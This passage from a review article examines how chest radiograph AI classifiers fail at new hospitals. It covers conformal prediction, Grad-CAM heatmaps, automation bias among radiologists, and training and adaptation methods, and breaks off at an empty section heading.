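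Separate cutoffs don't help if the images or the labels have changed. Hospitals A and B, which had identical radiographs and scores but different diagnoses, would get identical prediction sets unless they calibrated on local labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves more generally that labeled source images and unlabeled target images cannot guarantee coverage for every label with usefully small sets without an assumption about how labels relate to images at the target.

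One way to restore the guarantee is to assume covariate shift and give more weight to calibration patients whose images resemble the hospital's own. This works only if such patients exist. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested this method on software that outlines blood vessels in photographs of the retina. A second network could tell the sites apart perfectly, so hardly any calibration images resembled the new ones and the weights became useless. Chest radiographs probably have the same problem, since networks can also tell which hospital they came from almost perfectly.

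In the same retinal study, software guaranteed to miss at most 15% of vessel pixels missed 27% at a harder site, while still reporting 15%. Six labeled images from the new site were enough to restore a valid guarantee. But a labeled retinal photograph has a label for every pixel, so six radiographs with one label each would provide far less information. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage on their tissue slides with 1,000 local images.

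A shift detector cannot replace this recalibration. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks on tabular data from before and after COVID-19 arrived. Coverage was close to the 90% target in validation but afterward ranged from 12% to 100%. Two standard tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish the tasks that had lost coverage from those that had not.

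Even without a change of hospital, the guarantee applies only to the labels used in calibration. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had a model write ten draft reports for each examination and used conformal methods to select a set with a 70% chance of containing an acceptable one. During calibration, a draft counted as acceptable if a labeling program found that its findings were similar enough to those in the original report. Radiologists then judged the drafts against the images. With one method, which kept about five drafts per set, 67% to 68% of sets contained a draft they found acceptable, slightly below the target. The other method reached 75% to 76%, but only by keeping nearly all ten drafts.

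The program's ratings did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgments. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports, so agreement with those reports was a doubtful standard. These results come from one dataset and one report-writing model, but a hospital that calibrates on text-mined labels would face a similar gap between the label and the diagnosis.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

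Many systems overlay a heatmap on the radiograph to show which areas raised the score. A clinician might then distrust a pneumonia result if the bright area lies over the shoulder. Grad-CAM is a common way to make these maps, and the calculation is short for a DenseNet.

Let *A_k*(*u*) be feature *k* at position *u* of the network's final grid, and let *N* be the number of positions. The network's output is then *z* = Σ_k *w_k h_k* + *b*, where *h_k* = (1/*N*) Σ_u *A_k*(*u*) is the feature's average over the grid. Grad-CAM weights each feature by how much a small change in it would change *z*. Because of the averaging, this is *w_k*/*N* at every position. The weighted sum at position *u* is therefore

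*M*(*u*) = (1/*N*) Σ_k *w_k A_k*(*u*),

and adding it up over the whole grid gives

Σ_u *M*(*u*) = *z* − *b*.

Grad-CAM maps the score across positions in the image, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the resulting grid to cover the radiograph. For example, *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) stretches the map to 224 by 224 pixels and lays it over the X-ray in color. The enlarged map looks smooth, which can make it seem more precise than the original grid.

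Since *b* is the same for every patient, the map's total before negative values are removed contains no information beyond the score. A strongly positive map therefore does not independently confirm a high score. The location of the evidence could still be informative, because two patients can have the same score even if the evidence lies at the base of a lung in one and partly on the lettering in a corner of the image in the other.

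Early studies tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed more than those of other methods when they randomized a pneumonia network's weights or training labels. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) added tests of whether the maps cover the abnormality and stay similar after retraining. A map could pass all these tests and still accurately show the evidence behind a wrong diagnosis.

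### Whether a plausible heatmap means a correct result

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reveal individual errors at a new hospital. They ran a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, both trained at the NIH, on 25,554 radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each finding on each radiograph. Both networks kept their NIH thresholds, which transferred poorly, so there were many errors to detect.

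They measured a heatmap's plausibility by its "enrichment":

*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

Software outlined the lungs and heart to define the region. If 90% of the heat falls in a region that covers 60% of the image, *E* is 1.5. If the heat is spread evenly over the image, *E* is 1.

The researchers set out three hypotheses before the analysis. They expected heatmaps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and heatmaps for wrong flags to be less concentrated than those for correct ones. They also expected that adding enrichment to the network's confidence would improve failure detection at the new hospitals.

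The first hypothesis held only for the DenseNet, and only when each finding was compared separately. Its heatmaps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. For the transformer, concentration rose for some findings and fell for others. Heatmaps can therefore change when the hospital changes, but the direction of the change does not show whether the results have become less reliable.

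The table gives the results for the other two hypotheses, using only flagged findings. The first three rows are AUCs for separating correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 means chance performance.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Transformer, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| DenseNet, change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
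| Transformer, change from adding enrichment | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

Confidence predicted wrong results only modestly well at every hospital, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69 for the two networks. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment left a slightly higher share of wrong flags than keeping them all.

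The last two rows show the results for the third hypothesis. Chapagai and colleagues used half of the NIH test patients to fit two formulas. The first combined the margin with agreement between mirror images, and the second also included enrichment. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment for either network at any hospital. With more than 9,000 flags at the NIH and over 1,000 in Hanoi, the study was large enough to detect a useful improvement from enrichment.

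Wrong flags usually had heatmaps that looked as plausible as those of correct flags. For the DenseNet, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both kinds at every hospital. A confident wrong flag requires strong evidence for the finding, which usually lies in the chest, whether it comes from pneumonia or something that resembles it.

#### Why the relation reversed

At the NIH, the formula gave the DenseNet's enrichment a small negative weight because, after accounting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right, so the NIH formula lowered their ranking when it should have raised it. Two other heatmap methods, LIME (which hides parts of the image and records the effect on the score) and SHAP (which divides the score among the pixels by comparing the image with others), showed a similar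 change for the DenseNet, so the change was not due to Grad-CAM alone.

Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings. Suppose heatmaps for an enlarged heart are always compact and those for nodules always diffuse. If most heart flags at one hospital are wrong and most nodule flags are right, compact maps will accompany errors there. At a hospital with the opposite pattern, they will accompany correct results. A clinician could not use the maps to judge which heart flags to believe at either hospital. The data fit this account fairly well. Within single findings, the DenseNet's enrichment had a median AUC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

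Refitting the formula with labels from Hanoi corrected the sign but did not reliably improve detection of wrong flags. It did raise the DenseNet's AUC for detecting missed findings, by 0.024 in Hanoi and 0.030 at Stanford. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated evidence than true negatives, as expected of cases just below the threshold. However, confidence already identified many of these near misses, and a system that shows heatmaps only for flagged findings would not show them for missed ones. Chapagai and colleagues think local labels would be better used to reset thresholds and confidence scores.

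#### What enrichment leaves out

Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility. The region includes both lungs and the heart, so a pneumothorax map that highlights the heart can score as well as one that highlights the edge of the correct lung, though a radiologist would notice the difference. The study also compared the brightest point of each Grad-CAM map with outlines that radiologists had drawn on Stanford images. The point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. All of these findings were really present, so a misplaced bright spot does not prove that the result is wrong.

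Errors in the NIH labels could also have hidden a weak relation there, because some flags counted as wrong were probably right. This matters less at Stanford and in Hanoi, where several radiologists agreed on the labels. But some findings there were rare, and only 16 of the Stanford radiographs showed a pneumothorax. Chapagai and colleagues had not originally planned the analyses of single findings or the refitted formulas, and they call them exploratory.

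The results do not rule out other uses of heatmaps. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors. A developer doing this can look for a pattern across many images and then test it by editing them, whereas a clinician has only one heatmap for one patient. Chapagai and colleagues did not show their heatmaps to clinicians, so their study can't establish whether a radiologist would catch errors that the enrichment measure did not detect, or would trust a wrong result more because its heatmap looked right.

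## What clinicians do when the classifier is wrong

Since neither confidence scores nor heatmaps reliably identify wrong results, hospitals depend on clinicians to catch them. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), writing on behalf of five radiology societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, give the usual assurance that people understand the clinical context and so are more likely to recognize an inappropriate output and act on it. They also warn that people tend to favor an AI system's decision over a human one, especially when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff.

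A clinician relies on a classifier to the extent that its output changes the clinician's decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice, for example by dropping a correct diagnosis because the classifier's output differs. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice and keeping a wrong diagnosis.

### How a useful habit becomes harmful

Suppose a radiologist working alone gives the right yes-or-no answer for a share *u* of patients, and the classifier does so for a share *a*. When the two disagree, the radiologist can't tell who is right and switches to the classifier's answer in a share *r* of cases. Each switch gains a correct answer if the classifier was right and loses one if the radiologist was. The share of patients for whom only the classifier is right, minus the share for whom only the radiologist is right, always equals *a* − *u*. The radiologist's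 accuracy with the classifier is therefore

*u* + *r*(*a* − *u*).

If a radiologist is right 80% of the time alone, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and the radiologist defers to it in half of their disagreements, the radiologist's accuracy rises to 85%. If the classifier's accuracy then falls to 60% at a new hospital and the radiologist defers just as often, the radiologist's accuracy drops to 70%, ten points lower than without the classifier. A domain shift changes the classifier's accuracy immediately, but the radiologist starts deferring less often only after noticing the errors.

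Some evidence suggests that people defer more to more accurate programs. Morton's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* describes a Korean experiment in which readers looked for lung nodules with either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy program. Readers changed their decisions more often with the high-accuracy program. The researchers attribute this to trust, though correct suggestions may also be easier to accept because the image supports them.

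*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to testing the habit. In it, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct AI suggestions and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. Accuracy was around 80% when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% in the least experienced group and 45.5% in the most experienced. Everyone began with the same ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much those ten contributed to the drop. The size of the effect also may not carry over from mammograms to chest radiographs.

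### Deliberately wrong results on chest radiographs

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each patient, the radiologist decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan.

The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three they believed they were testing new programs, but one of the researchers had chosen the results by hand. The sham program reported "normal" for four patients with cancer and "abnormal" for eight without it, and was right about the other 78. That gave it a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 82% and an AUC of 0.87, similar to real products. One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, so the analysis covers only the other five.

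The program gave the same results in all three sessions. The sessions differed in whether the experimenter said the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in whether a box outlined the suspicious area in images the program classified as abnormal. The table gives the error rates for the 12 patients whose AI results were wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed (4 patients) | Unnecessary CT recommended (8 patients) |
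|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost always caught the four cancers when they worked alone, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they missed up to a third of them when they used the program. The false alarms are harder to interpret because, even without the program, the radiologists recommended a CT for about half of these eight healthy patients. The experimenter may have encouraged this by describing everyone as an older smoker and saying that the set contained more disease than usual.

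The estimates are imprecise because five radiologists and four cancers make only 20 readings per session. The percentages come from a statistical model, so they need not be multiples of 5%, as raw miss rates from 20 readings would be. The 95% interval for the 33.0% estimate runs from 21.5% to 46.9%, still above the interval for reading without AI, which ends at 16.0%.

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether presenting the program's results differently could reduce the harm. Deleting the result lowered false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5%, possibly because radiologists worry less about contradicting a program when nobody can look up the disagreement later. Missed cancers also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that could be due to chance. Showing boxes around the program's findings lowered misses to 20.7%, even though the program drew no box on the cancers it missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest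 that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for images marked normal. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnose eight chest radiographs with written advice. The advice was wrong for two of the eight, chosen at random. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants saw it labeled as coming from an AI system and the others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

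Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the gap for other physicians was about 38 points. Nobody read the images without advice, so these gaps combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Doctors who express doubts about AI may therefore follow its advice as readily as other doctors do.

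Gaube and colleagues also report that doctors varied widely, but each doctor saw too few cases with wrong advice, only two, to show that some radiologists are consistently easier to mislead. Of the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both cases and 28.3% diagnosed both correctly. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting the wrong advice each time, 25% would misdiagnose both and 25% would diagnose both correctly.

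*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest radiographs, with and without a real classifier's predictions. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability on a scale of 0 to 100. Seeing the classifier's prediction brought the radiologists' estimates 0.7 points closer to the reference when the prediction was off by less than 20 points, but moved them 16.8 points further away when it was off by more than 80.

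Such large errors were rare, with 371 estimates in that group and 176,130 in the most accurate one. If radiologists responded the same way at another hospital, and every prediction fell into one of these two groups, the average benefit would disappear once about 4% of predictions were off by more than 80 points. Yu and colleagues also found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size. A classifier moved from a hospital where pneumonia is common to one where it is rare would tend to overestimate. Yu and colleagues caution that their data don't show why radiologists responded this way.

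### Explanations and biased models

In a study by Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, the classifier's errors followed the kind of pattern that a shortcut produces. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, is the university's account of the study. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

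According to The Hospitalist, participants first saw two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions. About half also saw heatmaps. The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%. Predictions from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. The test favored heatmaps, because the highlighted area was the wrong place to look for pneumonia. A clinician would still have had to know what the colors meant and conclude that the model was using age. The participants were not radiologists, and each saw only a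 few biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice the pattern.

Written explanations may be more persuasive than heatmaps. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were not specialist radiologists, 80 chest radiographs each. Each image came with a suggested finding, which was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a sentence or two of generated text and 20 with both. They believed the suggestions came from four different programs, but a single network produced them all.

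Text alone led participants to rely too much on the program. Adding a heatmap reduced the problem, and the combination was the most useful of the four. Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Participants were more likely to accept a wrong finding if its explanation contained mostly true statements about the image, and more likely to reject a correct finding if its explanation was poor.

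An explanation helps a clinician catch errors only if it tends to be poor when the diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues found no useful link between the quality of heatmaps and the accuracy of diagnoses, so many explanations could be misleading after a domain shift.

Explanations can still help when the advice is right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, in which 222 physicians received only correct advice. Marking the abnormality on the radiograph improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%. The radiologists' gain of 3.4% was not statistically significant. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the same marks would have made errors more convincing.

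Good studies of AI explanations are scarce. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons interpreted brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

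### Readers who improve with AI or overrule it

The strongest evidence from clinical practice favors using the programs. HealthDay (2023) describes a trial at Seoul National University Hospital that randomly assigned patients to a reading with or without commercial software, with 5,238 in each group. The software improved detection of lung nodules that needed action without increasing false referrals. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* reports a smaller test in which twelve physicians read 230 chest radiographs twice. Their average AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with AI. Readers did better on average with both programs, even though both made mistakes.

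Sánchez reaches a similar judgment about medical AI in general. The evidence that AI improves detection includes large randomized trials, while the evidence that relying on it does harm comes from single studies or weaker designs. But a trial measures the net effect at a given level of accuracy. In the formula above, a positive result shows that *a* was higher than *u* at that hospital, or that the readers were good at choosing when to switch. It doesn't show what would happen if *a* fell.

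Some results suggest that AI feedback could still improve diagnosis after a large fall in the AI's accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers (the staff who take the images) and radiography students gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. With those figures, the AI would help on balance if it were right more than 26% of the time. However, the students lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, and the calculation treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad.

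Radiologists can also overrule a program repeatedly. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, ran commercial software on chest radiographs from 1,506 patients at a German hospital. Two chest specialists, who knew the software's findings, reviewed the cases where its results differed from the original report. They rejected 256 of its roughly 420 pneumonia findings, or about 61%, and around 70% of its fracture and nodule findings. Many of its mistakes were easy to recognize, such as a nipple shadow marked as a nodule.

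The specialists had an advantage that a clinician reading a new image lacks, because a colleague had already read each image without AI and reached the opposite conclusion. Kromrey and colleagues also had no independent test, such as CT, to show who was right, so some of the rejected results may have been correct.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a mammography study published in January 2026, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

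Telling clinicians to be more skeptical would also cause errors, because a radiologist at a hospital where the classifier works well would lose accuracy by ignoring it. In the mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists were right 61% of the time without AI and 65% with it, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. By the formula, their accuracy would rise this much if they switched to the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements. Their final decisions were wrong 70% of the time when they differed from the AI's.

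Checking also takes time, which AI is partly meant to save. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 chest radiographs without AI and a different 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and the time per image fell from about 66 seconds to 39. The images read with AI may have been easier, which could explain part of both changes. Faster reading need not mean poorer checking, but radiologists may save time by skipping a second independent look at the image. An eye-tracking pilot, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), found that showing a program's marks changed how long radiologists looked at chest radiographs and how much of the lungs their gaze covered.

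### How far experience protects

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists resisted it more often than other physicians, 41.7% of whom misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

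Yu and colleagues found that years of practice, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from using the classifier on chest radiographs. Radiologists who made more errors on their own did not reliably benefit more. These results average the effect over right and wrong predictions, so experienced radiologists could still be better at resisting the wrong ones while gaining less from the right ones.

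For the best readers, a program may even do net harm on hard cases. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* summarizes a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an older detection program. With the program, sensitivity to the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but sensitivity to the 15 most difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points for the six best readers. This fits the formula, since a reader with a high *u* has the least to gain from a program and the most to lose. However, the estimate of harm comes from only six readers, and its interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points.

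### Planted errors and the errors of a real shift

Bernstein and colleagues scattered 12 errors of two kinds among 90 patients. A domain shift can make a classifier fail on nearly every patient with a particular finding, as Chapagai and colleagues' NIH-trained DenseNet did with edema at Stanford. The biased models of Jabbour and colleagues produced clustered errors like these, but each clinician saw them in only a handful of cases.

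Clustering could make errors easier to notice, because a radiologist who sees the same mistake every day may stop believing the classifier on that point. How soon this happens depends on how well the classifier worked before. That DenseNet had already missed 58% of edema cases at the NIH. At that rate, five misses in a row would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so a radiologist would have little reason for alarm. Ten in a row would occur 0.4% of the time. If a radiologist saw the finding once a week, ten misses would take more than two months to accumulate, and someone would have to keep count to notice the run.

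The count would also be incomplete, because a radiologist recognizes a missed edema only by seeing it on the image despite the classifier's negative result or by learning the diagnosis later. If radiologists accept wrong negatives as often as they did in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, a fifth to a third of the misses would never enter the count. False alarms are easier to notice because each positive result draws the radiologist's attention.

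The experiments also differ from ordinary work. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, half of the patients had cancer, so the radiologists expected to find disease, and their mistakes could not harm any patient. The radiologists often read on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. In practice, fatigue and the rarity of disease could make automation bias worse, while responsibility for real patients could make clinicians more careful. Yu and colleagues could not examine whether radiologists adapted over time, because they mixed the conditions at random.

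None of these studies tested readers under a real domain shift that they had not been told about. Kromrey and colleagues came close in one respect, because they used commercial software on a hospital's ordinary patients, so its errors were real rather than planted. But the specialists knew they were resolving disagreements, and the software did not get worse during the study. A direct test would have radiologists work with a classifier for several weeks at a hospital where it performs well, then switch them without notice to images from another scanner or hospital where researchers know it fails. CT or another independent test would supply the correct diagnoses, and a second group would read the same images without AI. This would show how many of the classifier's errors go uncorrected before radiologists change their habits, which no experiment with a fixed share of planted errors can measure.

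## Training, adapting and testing a classifier for a new hospital

Clinicians catch only some of a classifier's errors, so it matters how many developers and hospitals can prevent. Most of the networks in the earlier experiments were trained on one hospital's images and used at another without changes. Developers can now train on images from many hospitals, so that no single scanner or patient group dominates. They can also pretrain a network on hundreds of thousands of unlabeled radiographs and finish its training with a few local cases. If only the disease frequency differs, recalibration is enough. The most optimistic view is that every kind of shift now has a remedy, and that a hospital that combines these remedies can treat domain shift as an ordinary installation problem.

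### Training on several hospitals

In *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021) trained DenseNet-121 networks on two of the four large public datasets, used a third to decide when to stop training, and tested on the fourth. They did this for six combinations of datasets and four findings. Ordinary training merges the two training datasets and draws each small batch of images at random. Their balanced version draws images from both datasets at every step and adds the two losses.

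Balanced sampling raised the mean AUC on the unseen dataset from 0.82 to 0.86. It helped in five of the six combinations and made no difference, to two decimal places, in the sixth. The largest gain, from 0.80 to 0.86, was at Stanford.

Balancing the batches seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement by itself. Each dataset supplied 27,520 training images, so a random batch of 64 would already contain between 24 and 40 images from each about 95% of the time. Another difference between the two procedures, such as the number of images per step, may have contributed.

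Hospitals can also train a network together without pooling their images. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' images and shares only the updated weights. Suleman and colleagues cite a study of 610,000 chest radiographs from five institutions in which jointly trained networks did better on external data than networks trained at one site.

Training on several hospitals mainly reduces the effects of acquisition and population shift, and it works best when the new hospital's machines and patients resemble some of those in the training data. The network can still use the hospital as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues built artificial cohorts with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals, and the networks still used the hospital to predict pneumonia when the pneumonia rates differed. A developer would have to balance the disease rates as well as the number of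 images. Even then, the network would not be adjusted for how common the disease is at the new hospital, or for what radiologists there mean by "consolidation".

### Pretraining without labels

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from a task that requires no labels. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a network first learns to classify everyday photographs, then trains on unlabeled medical images, and finally trains on labeled ones.

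In the second stage, the program makes two altered copies of each image, and the network turns every copy into a list of numbers, *v*. For copies *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

−log [ e^(sim(*v_i*, *v_j*)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} e^(sim(*v_i*, *v_k*)/τ) ].

Here sim measures how similar two lists are, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss penalizes near matches. The loss is small when the two copies of one radiograph have similar lists and other radiographs have different ones. If the two copies differ in brightness, the network can lower the loss by ignoring brightness, which should help when another hospital's images are paler.

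However, both copies of an image usually show the same left-right marker and the same traces of the scanner's processing. These details help the network tell one image from another, so pretraining can preserve shortcuts. Because pretraining uses no labels, it also can't teach the network how a new hospital assigns them.

Azizi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested the method on six medical tasks, including chest radiographs. On data from the original setting, it improved diagnostic accuracy by up to a relative 11.5%. In new settings, it needed between 1% and 33% of the local training data to match strong conventional networks. This is encouraging, but a third of a large dataset is still a lot of images to label. The researchers simulated the new settings with existing data rather than installing the networks in hospitals.

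*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) points out that this work studied only one training recipe, and that researchers have tended to assume, without testing, that newer chest radiograph encoders are robust. It tests four of these encoders, all trained to predict the encoding of hidden parts of an image, under image corruption, deliberate attacks and a shortage of labels.

### Adapting to the new hospital

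Fine-tuning continues a network's training on labeled cases from the hospital that will use the network. These cases reflect the hospital's machines, patients, disease frequency and labeling criteria, so fine-tuning can address every kind of shift present when the hospital collected them. It can also teach the network local labeling errors, which is why Cohen and colleagues oppose it. Fine-tuning produces a new classifier, which needs a test on patients who were not in its training data.

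A hospital may not be able to adapt a commercial product. Brady and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that every AI tool with regulatory approval was fixed and that hospitals could not tune it locally. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had drafted guidance that would let manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance.

Domain adaptation can make do with unlabeled images from the new hospital. A common version minimizes

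source classification loss + λ × (distance between source and target features).

The first term penalizes errors on the labeled source images, and the second penalizes differences in how the network encodes the two hospitals' images. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The distance can be measured with the MMD used in shift detection, or by how accurately a second network predicts which hospital an image came from.

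Adapting a classifier with unlabeled images from the new population can work well. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) cites an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which using unlabeled children's radiographs to adapt a network trained on adults raised its AUC in children from 0.893 to 0.963.

Matching the features across hospitals can also do damage when disease frequencies differ. Suppose the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals. The classifier then flags the same share of images, *f*, at each. If a share π of images show pneumonia, at least |*f* − π| of the classifier's answers are wrong, because flagging too many images causes false alarms and flagging too few misses cases. With pneumonia in 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, the error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 percentage points. Answering "no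 pneumonia" for every image would give a total of 35.4. Real methods match the features only partly, which limits both the benefit and the damage.

| Method | Needed from the new hospital | Shifts it can reduce | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on several hospitals | Nothing | Acquisition, population | Local disease frequency and labeling |
| Self-supervised pretraining | Nothing | Acquisition, population | Local disease frequency and labeling; some shortcuts |
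| Adaptation with unlabeled images | Images | Acquisition, population | Labeling; can backfire if disease frequency differs |
| Fine-tuning | Images and labels | All five | Later changes; errors in the local labels |

### Recent tests of foundation models

Testing foundation models should show how much large-scale pretraining can help. Inácio and colleagues trained six of these models and two conventional networks on adult radiographs from Hanoi to recognize five labels, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and "no finding". They then tested all eight on radiographs of other adults and on PediCXR, a collection of children's radiographs.

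The mean AUC was about 0.92 in adults and 0.78 in children, and every model's AUC fell by more than 0.10. The researchers tried retraining only the final layer, the last block of layers or the whole network. Retraining more layers on adults improved performance in children on average, though not for every model. The models that did best in adults did not necessarily lose the least in children.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from the labels, because an adult training image counted as positive if any of three radiologists marked the finding, while a single radiologist labeled each child's image. The benchmark also has no network trained on children, so it doesn't show what AUC was achievable. Still, the loss is about as large as the worst one between hospitals that Pooch and colleagues found in 2019, so pretraining did not protect these models from a large loss on a new dataset of younger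 patients. A defender of the models could argue that nobody should use an adult classifier on children anyway.

Pretraining also makes it harder to find an external test. RAD-DINO, one of the six models, was pretrained on collections that include the Boston and Stanford images. A test at either hospital therefore uses images from a source already in the pretraining data, even if the labels were not used. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) avoids this problem with TAIX-Ray, a collection of bedside radiographs from University Hospital RWTH Aachen. The hospital released it in April 2026, after all the public models in the study had been released.

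Models that accept both images and text can sometimes answer questions about a radiograph without using it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares general models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, and medical ones such as MedGemma, with models that receive only text. If the wording of a question gives away the answer, a text-only model can get it right, so a high score is no evidence that the other models used the radiograph. A model that ignored the image would also appear unaffected by a change of scanner.

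These models can nevertheless be useful for diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten of them on real hospital cases. On the 195 cases for which every model returned a diagnosis, the models' diagnoses scored about as well as the hospital ward's. The cases included CT and MRI scans, so the study is weak evidence about reading a single chest radiograph from an unfamiliar machine. Several of the models, such as GPT-5.1, now have stronger successors.

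### The CXR-LT 2026 challenge

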